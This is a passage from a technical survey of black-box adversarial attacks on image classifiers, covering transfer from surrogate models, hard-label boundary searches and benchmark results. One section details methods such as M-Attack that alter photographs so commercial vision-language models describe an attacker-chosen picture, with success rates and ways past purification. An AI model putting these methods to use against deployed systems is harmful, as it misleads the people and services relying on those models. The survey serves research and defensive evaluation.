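The first step needs only hard labels, and the attacker can reuse the results for every later photograph. Many of the links are so intuitive that an attacker might guess them without any queries.

The researchers merged ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones and gave 15 to the surrogates and 15 to the targets. In an easier split, the surrogates and targets each had some kinds of dogs, cats and vehicles. In a harder one, the surrogates had all the dogs and the targets had all the cats and most of the vehicles. The researchers also used ImageNet surrogates to attack networks trained on Places365, photographs of 365 kinds of places, which shares only about ten classes with ImageNet. The perturbation budget was 16/255 throughout.

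They compared a targeted version of MI-FGSM with an attack that makes the surrogate's internal layers respond as they do to the stand-in class. The table shows the share of photographs that the target classified as the chosen class, averaged over the pairs of chosen and stand-in classes.

| Test | Pairs | MI-FGSM | Internal layers | Range for internal layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier split | 11 | 7% | 33% | 2–69% |
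| Harder split | 10 | 5% | 21% | 6–45% |
| Places365, shared classes | 8 | 3% | 44% | 21–81% |
| Places365, no shared class | 12 | 2% | 26% | 7–60% |

Losing a shared class made little difference to MI-FGSM because the attack hardly worked even with one. The stronger attack lost about 17 points on Places365, but the two rows cover different classes, so the comparison isn't clean.

These rates apply only to classes that have a good stand-in, because the researchers picked pairs with strong links. An attacker who needs some other class would probably do much worse. Even a strong link didn't guarantee success. The target tended to label boats as large vehicles, but altering photographs to look like boats produced the label "large vehicle" only 2% of the time.

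### Similar architectures and undefended targets

Some attackers who can query the target use its answers to adjust a group of surrogates. A typical method gives each surrogate $k$ a weight $w_k$ and looks for the change

$$\delta(w) = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \sum_k w_k L_k(x + \delta,\, y),$$

where $L_k$ is that surrogate's loss. It sends the result to the target, changes the weights according to the answer, and tries again. Inventors of such methods had reported high success rates after only a few queries.

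*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) argues that these results came from favourable tests. The methods' inventors had paid little attention to how the choice of surrogates affected results, seldom attacked robust models, and didn't check whether adjusting the weights helped. Pool sizes also differed widely, with six of the eight published methods listed in the paper using three or four surrogates, one using ten and one using 20.

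The benchmark covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same query limits for every attack. In some settings, the surrogates share the target's architecture family. In others, they come from different families, or the target is a robust model. The benchmark also includes two kinds of simple baseline. One makes no queries to refine the attack, and the other weights all surrogates equally and queries the target only to check whether an example has worked.

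Surrogates from the target's own family transferred well, but success fell sharply with surrogates from other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that most of the reported gains came from the similarity between surrogate and target, not from the design of the attacks. The published methods did worse than the baselines in every scenario, and adjusting the weights never beat equal weights. Robust targets remained an open problem, as they were for ordinary transfer attacks at small budgets.

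Using the target's answers to set the surrogates' weights was not worthwhile, probably partly because the weights can only mix directions that the surrogates already provide. If none of the surrogates has much in common with the target, no set of weights will fix that. This is mildly good news for an attacker who sees only labels, since one label is still enough to check whether an example worked.

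Instead of reweighting the surrogates, Jalwana and colleagues retrained them on the target's labels, but this also brought only a small gain. They used a robust network to gradually turn photographs into another class and searched for the point where the target's label changed. They then trained two-class surrogates on images from either side of that point. With 10,000 such images per class, this improved the attack by 5.1% over pure transfer.

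Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, compared transfer directly with attacks that use only labels. They argue that a success rate alone can mislead. A robust surrogate needs a large change before it makes a mistake, and a change that large will fool almost any weaker target, whatever its direction. They therefore measured the average size of the change needed to fool the target and computed a score

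$$T = \frac{d_{\text{label}} - d_{\text{transfer}}}{d_{\text{label}} - d_{\text{white}}},$$

where the three distances belong to the best of several label-only attacks, the transfer attack and the best of several white-box attacks. A score of 1 means that transfer is as good as having the target's parameters, 0 means that it is no better than a label-only attack, and a negative score means that it is worse.

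The study tested 48 ImageNet networks on 100 photographs, excluding surrogates with an architecture similar to the target's. White-box attacks fooled one target on half of the photographs with an average change of 0.19 brightness steps per pixel value, while label-only attacks needed 9.7. An attacker who picked a surrogate at random had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the label-only attacks. The average score over all targets was below zero. With the best single surrogate for each target, it was positive but less than 0.5.

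The comparison favours transfer by assuming that the attacker knows exactly how far to move along the surrogate's direction. In practice, finding that distance would take a few queries. But the comparison also favours the label-only attacks by allowing them 2,000 queries per photograph. An attacker limited to 20 might accept a larger change. Still, the result makes it hard to defend the common belief that any reasonable surrogate will work.

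### One image instead of an average

An average transfer rate of 20% doesn't determine how much repeated attempts on the same image help. If every attempt on every image independently has a 20% chance of success, five attempts give a $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$ chance of at least one success. But if one image in five always transfers and the others never do, the chance for a randomly chosen image is still 20% after five attempts.

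Real images fall in between, but there is evidence that difficulty depends heavily on the image. Maho and colleagues found that when one transfer attack needed a large change to a photograph, other attacks on the same pair of models usually did too. Trying another method after a failure is therefore less likely to succeed than the average rates suggest. Switching surrogates may help more. The surrogate that worked best overall for a target was the best choice for only about 60% of the photographs, and choosing the best one for each photograph raised the score to about 0.5.

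The attack's success also depends on the subject of the photograph. In Inkawhich and colleagues' easier test, when the target was "snake", the attack succeeded on 84% of photographs of monkeys but 32% of those of clothes. When the target was "beetle", the rates ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi. The best starting subject changed with the target, so an attacker can't rely on one kind of photograph for every target.

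These patterns, like Katzir and Elovici's own figures, suggest that the image is a good predictor of whether an attack will succeed. An average success rate across many image subjects would therefore overstate the chances of an attacker who must use a photograph of clothes.

### Tests that understate the attacker

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. Suya and colleagues object that a real attacker cares about time rather than steps and has no reason to stop while the attack is still improving. They instead ran 11 attacks for 30 minutes per batch of images.

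In targeted attacks on a DenseNet, the success rate of MIDI-FGSM, which adds random resizing to MI-FGSM, rose from less than 20% to nearly 80%. This took less time than 40 steps of a more elaborate attack. Another attack improved from about 75% to 85%. MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind SMI-FGSM after 100 steps, but each of its steps took about half as long, so it did better when both ran for the same time.

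Inkawhich and colleagues ran both attacks for only ten steps, so the very low rates for targeted MI-FGSM may be due as much to the early stop as to the missing classes. More steps can also erase the advantage of techniques designed to improve transfer. When Richards and colleagues used 250 to 1,000 steps, these techniques made little or no difference compared with plain PGD.

An attacker can't easily tell when to stop altering an image. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the altered images fooled the surrogates almost 100% of the time within a few steps, but the success rate on the target kept rising long after that, so stopping then would lose much of the benefit. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, however, success peaked after about ten steps, while the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end. In both cases, the surrogate's results were a poor guide to when to stop. An attacker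 with hard-label access could check progress by occasionally sending an example to the target, but one with a single attempt would have to guess.

Weak baselines can also hide an attacker's real strength. One published attack combined four surrogates with the target's scores and needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues added the same four surrogates to Square in a simple way: they tried transferred examples first and ran Square only on the images where those failed. This took 117 queries on average and always succeeded. These figures are for an attacker who sees scores, so they don't carry over directly to one who sees only labels.

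Hard targets remain difficult. With a generous perturbation budget and an ordinary target, almost every untargeted attack in the survey's tests succeeded nearly 100% of the time. When Suya and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255, some attacks' success rates fell below 60%. Against an adversarially trained target, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. Suya and colleagues recommend that researchers include these harder cases, since easy cases can't show which attack is better.

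### What a defender can test

A defender doesn't know which surrogate an attacker will use and can't try them all. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing a small number that differ as much as possible in their similarity to the defender's own model. They measure similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA). The defender runs the same inputs through two networks and, for each network, makes a table of how similar its internal responses are for every pair of inputs. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, then

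$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\,\text{HSIC}(L, L)}},$$

where HSIC is a measure of how strongly the two tables depend on each other. The result is between 0 and 1.

Cox and Bunzel advise using at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more. At least one should have a CKA of about 0.55 or higher with the defender's model, and at least one about 0.35 or lower. The defender then estimates the overall risk by regression, instead of assuming that one surrogate represents the others. Most pairs of convolutional networks have a CKA between 0.32 and 0.57, so few ready-made networks will meet the upper threshold, and a defender may have to train a second copy of their own design.

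Cox and Bunzel report no experiment with this procedure, and parts of their argument for it are weak. To show that full testing is infeasible, they cite the 25 shared adversarial directions that Tramèr and colleagues found, but that figure doesn't hold for convolutional networks. They also cite a proof about outliers in training data, which is a different problem from altered inputs. Their practical advice doesn't depend on either point, because the number of possible surrogates is unlimited.

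TransferBench's results suggest that defenders should focus on the surrogates most similar to the target. A defender has the training data, the class list and the architecture, so they can build a far better surrogate than most outsiders could. If attacks from that surrogate rarely work, attacks from an outsider's model probably won't do much better, although a fair test of a robust model requires a robust surrogate. The defender should also run each attack well past the usual number of steps and record the results for each image, because even when the average success rate is low, attacks from nearly every surrogate could succeed on a few images or a whole class.

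## Have better transfer methods changed the result?

Better transfer methods have changed the result for some targets. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that six commercial models would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. This worked 60% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, and the attack made no queries while altering the photographs. Untargeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks have also become much stronger since 2016, but networks trained on adversarial examples remain hard to fool.

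### Five ways to avoid overfitting the surrogate

Running a long attack on one surrogate is like training a model on too little data. The image comes to fit the surrogate's peculiarities and may fail on other networks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, sort the remedies into five kinds. Four of them each change one part of a PGD step, which can be written as

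$$g_i = \mu\, g_{i-1} + \nabla_x L\big(f'(T(x_i)),\, y\big), \qquad x_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\big).$$

In plain PGD, $\mu$ is 0, $T$ leaves the image alone, $f'$ is the ordinary surrogate and $L$ is the usual loss.

MI-FGSM steadies the gradient with momentum, setting the decay factor $\mu$ to 1. Recurring directions build up, while directions that flip from step to step cancel out. Later versions also compute the gradient at a point slightly further along the current direction.

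Other attacks use $T$ to vary the input. Diverse Inputs (DI), from 2019, randomly resizes and pads the image before most steps, so a change that works only at one exact size and position helps little. Later methods shift the image, scale its pixel values, add noise or mix in another photograph.

Feature attacks replace $L$ with an objective that pushes the response of one of the surrogate's internal layers away from that layer's response to the original image, rather than lowering the correct class's score. Middle layers tend to detect shapes and textures that other networks also use, whereas the last layers are specific to one model. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared layers, attacks on a middle layer always transferred best, and attacks on the last layer did much worse.

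The attacker can also modify the surrogate, $f'$, to make its gradients smoother. One way is to train it on adversarial examples. Another is to keep its weights but replace its abrupt on-off functions with linear ones when computing gradients.

The remaining method trains a generator on many photographs to produce changes that fool the surrogate. The attacker clips the generator's output to the perturbation budget. Training is slow, but each new photograph then takes only one pass.

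### Which gains survive a fair comparison

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested 23 transfer attacks against 11 defences, counting Google Cloud Vision as a defence. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 as the main surrogate and $\varepsilon = 16/255$. The table gives untargeted error rates for PGD and one strong or well-known attack of each kind. ViT is a transformer, and the robust network was trained on adversarial examples made with PGD.

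| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Robust network | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 22.1% | 55% |
| MI-FGSM (steadier gradient) | 85.7% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 22.6% | 61% |
| DI (varied input) | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 22.9% | 65% |
| FIA (internal features) | 97.5% | 88.4% | 61.8% | 25.1% | 74% |
| IAA (modified surrogate) | 99.5% | 83.9% | 50.2% | 23.0% | 79% |
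| GAPF (generator) | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 23.4% | 94% |

The gains on ordinary networks are large, especially on those least like the surrogate. But the robust network already misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered photographs, and the best attack in the table added only about three percentage points. The only method that was much more effective against it reached 62.0%, using a robust surrogate and a budget twice as large as the one the network had trained on.

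The gains also depend on how large a perturbation is allowed. At a limit of 8/255, GAPF's success rate on ViT fell from 72.5% to 22.9%, while DI still fooled DenseNet-121 91.6% of the time.

On Google Cloud Vision, the researchers sent 100 photographs per attack and counted a success when the top label changed. This excludes errors the service was already making, but it counts a harmless change to a near-synonym. It is also much easier than removing every acceptable label, as the 2022 cloud study required, which may be why even PGD reached 55%. With 100 photographs, GAPF's 94% is consistent with a true rate of about 88% to 97%, and PGD's 55% with about 45% to 64%. The generator was clearly better, but most of the smaller differences could be chance. The researchers did not test random noise, so it is unclear how much of PGD's 55% is due to transfer.

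Some published improvements disappeared under equal settings. Newer input-variation attacks averaged the gradients of several altered copies at each step, but had been compared with DI using a single copy. From an Inception-v3 surrogate to ResNet-50, a 2021 attack with 20 copies beat DI with one copy by 68.62% to 65.38%. When both used 20 copies, DI won by 76.46% to 68.62%. DI and the image-shifting attack, both from 2019, were consistently the best input-variation attacks, and Admix, the newest, was among the weakest.

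Two other benchmarks gave partly similar results. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested combinations of these techniques on ten networks, using each as a surrogate for the others. The attacks used $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on 5,000 photographs that every target had classified correctly. The best combination, which used noise, dropped patches, resizing, shifting and look-ahead momentum, cut the targets' accuracy to 42.42%, averaged over all the surrogates. Adding pixel scaling or Admix made the attack slightly weaker, and the choice between three kinds of momentum changed the result by only 0.04 points. Like most tests of transfer, the benchmark assumes that the attacker has the target's training data.

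*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 transfer attacks and found that success rose clearly over seven years, although DI still beat some later methods. The best untargeted attack, SIA, applies several transformations to a single image. Combined with an ensemble of surrogates, it succeeded 78.5% of the time on average, the highest rate of 98 pairings. In a separate test of 12 networks from four families, examples transferred well within each family and also between ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, and Swin, a transformer family. Networks therefore don't need to share a basic design for examples to transfer well between them.

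### What the gains cost in visible distortion

Judging by the average signal-to-noise ratios that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report, the root mean square change under the same budget of 16/255 was roughly 10 brightness steps for PGD and DI, 14 for GAPF and 15 for MI-FGSM. DI therefore gained its success with almost no extra change to the image by this measure. GAPF, the generator, changed the image more, but that can't fully explain its advantage, since MI-FGSM changed it at least as much and fooled ViT less than half as often.

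Ten graduate students compared pairs of altered images and judged the generators' images to be the worst. Generators also tend to add much the same pattern to every photograph. Nearly all the images from one generator, CDA, were labeled "harp", which would make the attack easy to spot.

The pattern also affects which defence works. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, let through 13.1% of the PGD examples but 62.0% of CDA's. A cleaning network trained on smoother patterns let through 78.9% of the PGD examples but only 3.9% of CDA's. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence therefore can't be sure which method to choose.

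### From four surrogates to 64

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different team from the one that tested five networks in 2016, used up to 64 ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. They ran targeted attacks on 100 photographs at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and found that the success rate roughly followed

$$\text{rate} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates and the constants depend on the target and the chosen class. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. This obviously can't continue past 100%.

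By the earlier arithmetic on shared gradients, going from four surrogates to 64 would raise the cosine with a new network's gradient from about 0.08 to about 0.17. But in practice, when the researchers simply averaged the gradients of many ordinary surrogates, the gradients cancelled out so thoroughly that the attack stalled. They had to use an optimiser that searches for directions the surrogates have in common.

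With that optimiser, targeted attacks towards "car" or "ship" succeeded 58% to 79% of the time on three networks outside the ensemble. In 2016, attacks using four surrogates succeeded 11% to 46% of the time, with much larger changes to the images. Targeted transfer between ImageNet networks therefore no longer seems nearly impossible, at least when all the models are trained on the same photographs. The claim that large ensembles also break adversarial training is less well supported, because the two adversarially trained targets used early methods that train on single-step examples.

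Large ensembles take a lot of computation, but an attacker doesn't have to run every surrogate at every step. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, running two surrogates at a time instead of all four cut the time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and lowered average untargeted success only from 45.2% to 44.4%.

### Making commercial models describe another picture

The highest targeted rates on commercial systems come from attacks on CLIP's image encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker picks a picture $x'$ that the model should see instead and looks for the change

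$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(E_k(x+\delta),\, E_k(x')\big),$$

where $E_1, \dots, E_K$ are public encoders. The 2024 scaling study used 12 of them. It counted a success when the model's description mentioned the chosen object, even if it also mentioned the original one. At 16/255, "cat" appeared in 99% of GPT-4o's descriptions, 91% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 92% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. At 8/255, the rates were 58%, 56% and 40%. "Car" was much harder, with 42% to 52% at the larger budget.

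Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, needed only three encoders. They noticed that failed attacks spread a vague pattern evenly over the image, and that the models often described the result as blurry or abstract. Their method, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the altered image at each step, enlarges it to full size and matches its embedding to that of the chosen picture, which forces recognisable details into each region. At 16/255, it succeeded on 95% of 100 photographs against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

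The researchers had the target model describe both the altered photograph and the chosen picture, and a language model scored how similar the descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as success, so a description could pass with only some of the chosen content. The success rate against GPT-4o fell from 95% to 13% on a stricter test, which required the description to include every keyword that people had assigned to the chosen picture.

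Zhao, Li and colleagues found a flaw in M-Attack. The gradients of two overlapping crops are nearly perpendicular, because CLIP's transformers cut an image into a fixed grid of squares and moving the crop slightly changes what every square contains. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops, adds momentum, and also aims at a few pictures similar to the chosen one. This raised the cosine between successive gradients from almost 0 to about 0.2. The table shows M-Attack-V2's success rates with four CLIP encoders, judged by GPT-6.1 Sol in the same way.

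| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs | 16/255, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 60% | 53% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 61% | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 76% | 61% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 97% | not tested | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 95% | 88% | 35% |

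The fourth column of rates comes from a larger test, and the other columns use 100 pairs of pictures. The larger test is more reliable, because another run at 16/255 gave 58% for GPT-6 Luna instead of 76%. Adding two encoders of other types raised the rates on the three GPT-6 models to between 73% and 83%. M-Attack-V2 beat a rival attack by 24 to 32 points on those models when both used the same surrogates, so its advantage doesn't come only from better encoders.

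Newer models can be harder or easier to fool than older ones. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% of photographs with GPT-4o to 40% with GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

People told to look for altered photographs spotted 42% of those altered at 16/255 and 27.4% of those altered at 8/255. Cleaning the image can stop the attack only if the cleaning is strong. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 97% of the time after the image was saved as a JPEG, 72% after light purification with a diffusion model, and 7% after heavy purification. Heavy purification nearly regenerates the image, so it may also remove details that users need.

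### Why shared encoders could help the attacker

A model that answers questions about images usually has an image encoder that passes its output to a language model. Developers of open models often start from a public encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists LLaVA and OpenFlamingo as using CLIP ViT-L/14, which is also the study's surrogate. The attacker therefore has the exact parameters of these targets' image encoder. If the altered photograph produces nearly the same embedding as the chosen picture, the language model receives little information that could correct the mistake.

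The companies that make the commercial models in these tests don't say which encoders they use, so outsiders can't confirm that the models share one. Even without shared weights, encoders trained on huge collections of captioned web images may learn similar features. These encoders also have no fixed list of classes. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong label in 2016 needed a surrogate trained on that class or a similar one, whereas an attacker using CLIP needs only a picture of the thing that label names.

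Some indirect evidence suggests that the match between encoders matters. Attacks using two CLIP models that divide the image into 32-pixel squares succeeded 70% of the time against Claude 3.7, compared with only 6% for two models that use 14-pixel squares. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 14-pixel models did better, by 92% to 59%. Zhao, Li and colleagues used results like these to choose their four encoders, so the attack on the newer models benefited from earlier queries to their predecessors. Reasoning seems to offer little protection. M-Attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1, and Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models reason only in text and share their vision components with the versions that don't reason.

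The recent success, however, needed better ways of using surrogates as well as better surrogates. AttackVLM, a 2023 method that also matches CLIP embeddings but doesn't use crops, never exceeded 5% on the six newest models.

### Whether these models count as hard-label classifiers

A model that describes images in free text gives an attacker more than a single label, but it can also be prompted to return only a label. *Grounding-Driven Attack* does this by telling its targets to act as image classifiers and reply with only a category name. A company that sorted photographs this way would have a hard-label classifier, and an attacker could directly use an attack that works without seeing any answers.

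The published rates wouldn't carry over exactly to a classifier, because a description can mention both the original subject and the chosen one, while a classifier has to pick one. The wording of the prompt and the list of allowed categories could also change the answer. The loose similarity test probably overstates how often a classifier would return the chosen label, and the requirement to match every keyword probably understates it.

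None of these attacks trains a surrogate on the target's outputs. They work because capable public encoders now exist for everyday images, but attackers in more specialised fields may not have such encoders.

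## What replaced substitute models when only labels are visible?

Attackers who see only labels now mostly search for adversarial examples by querying the target itself. Brendel and colleagues found substitutes cumbersome and in 2017 proposed the Boundary Attack instead, the first such search to work on large photographs and deep networks. It used more than a million queries per photograph. By 2026, an untargeted search could fool an ordinary ImageNet network on two-thirds of photographs within 100 queries. Surrogates are also being used again, to provide starting points and directions for these searches.

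### Walking along the boundary

A white-box attack usually starts from the original image and moves away until the label changes. The Boundary Attack works in the opposite direction:

1. Find an image that the target already gets wrong. In an untargeted attack, random pixel values will usually do. In a targeted attack, use any image that the target assigns to the chosen class.
2. Move this image a little in a random direction, keeping it at the same distance from the original, and query the target.
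3. If the label is still wrong, move the image slightly closer to the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one. Repeat from step 2.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Where the boundary is roughly flat, about half of the sideways steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It stops when the steps towards the original have shrunk close to zero.

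The table compares the size of the final change with that produced by three white-box attacks. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary as if all the boundaries were flat. The figures are median root mean square changes, measured in brightness steps and converted from the paper's squared distances.

| Attack | Uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | 52 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
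| DeepFool | Gradients | 17 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| C&W | Gradients | 12 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels only | 15 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Using only labels, the Boundary Attack got about as close to the original image as the best white-box attacks, but it had to run the network far more times. For one photograph on ResNet-50, DeepFool ran the network forwards about 7 times and backwards 37 times, while the Boundary Attack ran it forwards 1.2 million times. Each of the Boundary Attack's runs is a query, so at the price of $2.40 per 1,000 quoted earlier, they would cost about $2,900.

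Most of those queries add precision that an attacker can't use. An ordinary 8-bit image records only whole brightness steps, so a typical change of 0.08 steps would largely disappear when the attacker saved the file. A much shorter search can be enough. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, which would cost about $24, the image clearly looked like a cat to people, but the network still labeled it "Dalmatian".

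Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai services, one for brands and one for celebrities, ignoring the confidence scores. These were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few of the changes were as small as those that fooled the ImageNet networks, but most had a root mean square of about 8 to 25 steps. The paper shows five examples for each service and gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether the search did better than the transferred examples that other researchers sent to Clarifai in 2016.

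### Fewer queries per image

HopSkipJump, from 2020, replaces the random walk with steps in an estimated direction. It queries random points around a point on the boundary and uses their labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It then takes a larger step in that direction and returns to the boundary by binary search. The number of labels needed grows with the number of pixels, as in the earlier calculation for a flat boundary.

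Other attacks search over directions. For a direction $\theta$, let $g(\theta)$ be the distance from the original image $x$ to the first misclassified point in that direction. The attacker wants the direction with the smallest $g(\theta)$. Binary search can measure $g(\theta)$, but doing this for every candidate direction takes many queries. Sign-OPT, also from 2020, needs only one query per candidate. It nudges the direction by a small random amount $\sigma u$ and tests the point at the old distance:

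$$\operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta+\sigma u)-g(\theta)\big)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } f\Big(x+g(\theta)\,\dfrac{\theta+\sigma u}{\lVert\theta+\sigma u\rVert}\Big)=y,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the target still gives the correct label $y$, the boundary is further away in the new direction; otherwise, it is closer. Sign-OPT combines many such answers to decide how to turn the ray.

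For $L_\infty$ budgets, RayS simplifies the search by considering only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, as in FGSM. It starts with every value moving up, reverses large blocks of pixels, then smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. A later attack, ADBA, compares two reversals, which avoids measuring both distances exactly.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DPAttack, which improved the starting direction. DPAttack begins with a patchy pattern of increases and decreases in pixel values, based on how quickly brightness varies across the photograph. It then reverses whole patches, because arbitrary blocks would cut through them. On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 0.078 away in the first direction, compared with 0.354 for ADBA. The table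 gives untargeted success rates on the same network at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, or about 13 of 255 steps.

| Attack | Within 50 queries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% |

Each rate comes from 200 photographs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. HopSkipJump was still at 21% after 5,000 queries, which suggests it got stuck under these settings.

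A version of DPAttack with a fixed patch size succeeded on 37% of the photographs within ten queries. Ten labels give almost no information about direction in a space of 150,528 values, so those successes must come mainly from the starting pattern. That pattern is in effect a kind of noise that ordinary networks handle badly, much like the random patterns that worked surprisingly well on commercial services in 2022.

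DPAttack also worked on commercial services in 2026. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it succeeded on every photograph sent to Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, 90% of those sent to Baidu and 75% of those sent to Tencent. Each success took 19 or 20 queries on average, about 15 of which were used to choose the patch size. ADBA's success rates ranged from 33% to 83%. As with the earlier cloud tests, these rates depend on how strictly one matches a service's labels to the true class.

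Adversarial training still helps the defender. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet network on 48.5% of images and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 21.0%. RayS fooled them on 44.5% and 20.5%, so DPAttack's cleverer starting point helped little against these networks.

Targeted searches still take many queries, partly because, according to *GuidedRay*, most directions never reach the chosen class at any distance. On ImageNet, a direction taken from an image of some other class reached the chosen class 0.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a direction taken from an image of the chosen class. *GuidedRay* therefore rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to an image of the chosen class, tests each resulting direction with one query until one reaches that class, and then continues with RayS.

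Within 5,000 queries, this succeeded 81.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. On ImageNet, it succeeded only 40.2% of the time, even at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ (51 of 255 steps). Having 30 images of the chosen class instead of one raised the ImageNet rate to 77.4%. On two hardened CIFAR-10 networks, the rate was 5.7%.

### Failed transfers as starting points

The hybrid attack that Suya and colleagues tested in 2019 starts a search from each example that failed to transfer, because that example has probably moved part of the way towards a region that the target misclassifies. The attack still measures the perturbation budget from the original image.

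The table gives the average number of queries per successful example in targeted attacks on ordinary networks. AutoZOOM and NES search by estimating the gradient from the target's scores.

| Dataset | Search | Starting from the original | Trying transfer first | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 | 82% |
| MNIST | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 77% |
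| CIFAR-10 | NES | 1,091 | 340 | 69% |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | 32% |
| ImageNet | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | 23% |

The paper's claim of over 75% fewer queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 holds only for AutoZOOM. The smaller reduction on ImageNet may be more interesting, because nearly all of it came from examples that had failed to transfer. Only 3.4% of the ImageNet examples transferred directly, compared with more than 60% on the small datasets, where each direct transfer needed just one query. An image that misses its target class, one of 1,000, can still shorten the search for that class by a fifth or more.

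Starting from adversarial examples made on ordinary local models reduced the number of queries needed to attack a robust CIFAR-10 network by less than 4%. With robust local models, the reduction rose to 21% for AutoZOOM and 32% for NES.

Suya and colleagues also retrained the local models during the attack, using the target's outputs. On MNIST, this cut the average number of queries by about another third, from 282 to 194 with AutoZOOM and from 1,000 to 671 with NES. On CIFAR-10, where retraining had lowered the transfer rate, the average rose from 276 to 459 with AutoZOOM and from 340 to 427 with NES.

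Attacking the easiest images first reduced the number of queries much more. On the robust CIFAR-10 network, finding ten adversarial examples beyond those that transferred directly took 26,336 queries when the images were attacked in random order. Ranking the images by how quickly attacks fooled the local models reduced this to 3,465, and ranking them by the target's scores reduced it to 1,248. An attacker who sees only labels could use only the first ranking, because the second requires scores.

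### Surrogate gradients in a label-only search

The attacker in those experiments always saw the classifier's scores. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added surrogate models to a search that uses only labels.

A rough calculation shows why even a poor surrogate could help. For a colour photograph, the flat-boundary formula implies that an attacker needs about 380 labels to estimate a direction with a cosine of 0.04. That is also the highest average cosine found between the gradients of ImageNet networks in 2016, and computing a surrogate's gradient takes no queries. (The 2016 figures describe gradients at the original photograph, so the agreement near the boundary could be better or worse.)

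The difficulty is deciding how much to trust the surrogate. Brunner and colleagues' attack from 2018 used a weight set by hand. Ma and colleagues' attack, Prior-OPT, measures the weight on the target. It first combines many random directions, at one label each, into a single rough estimate $r$, perpendicular to the surrogate's direction $p$. It then nudges the ray along each of the two, measures by binary search how far the boundary moves, and computes

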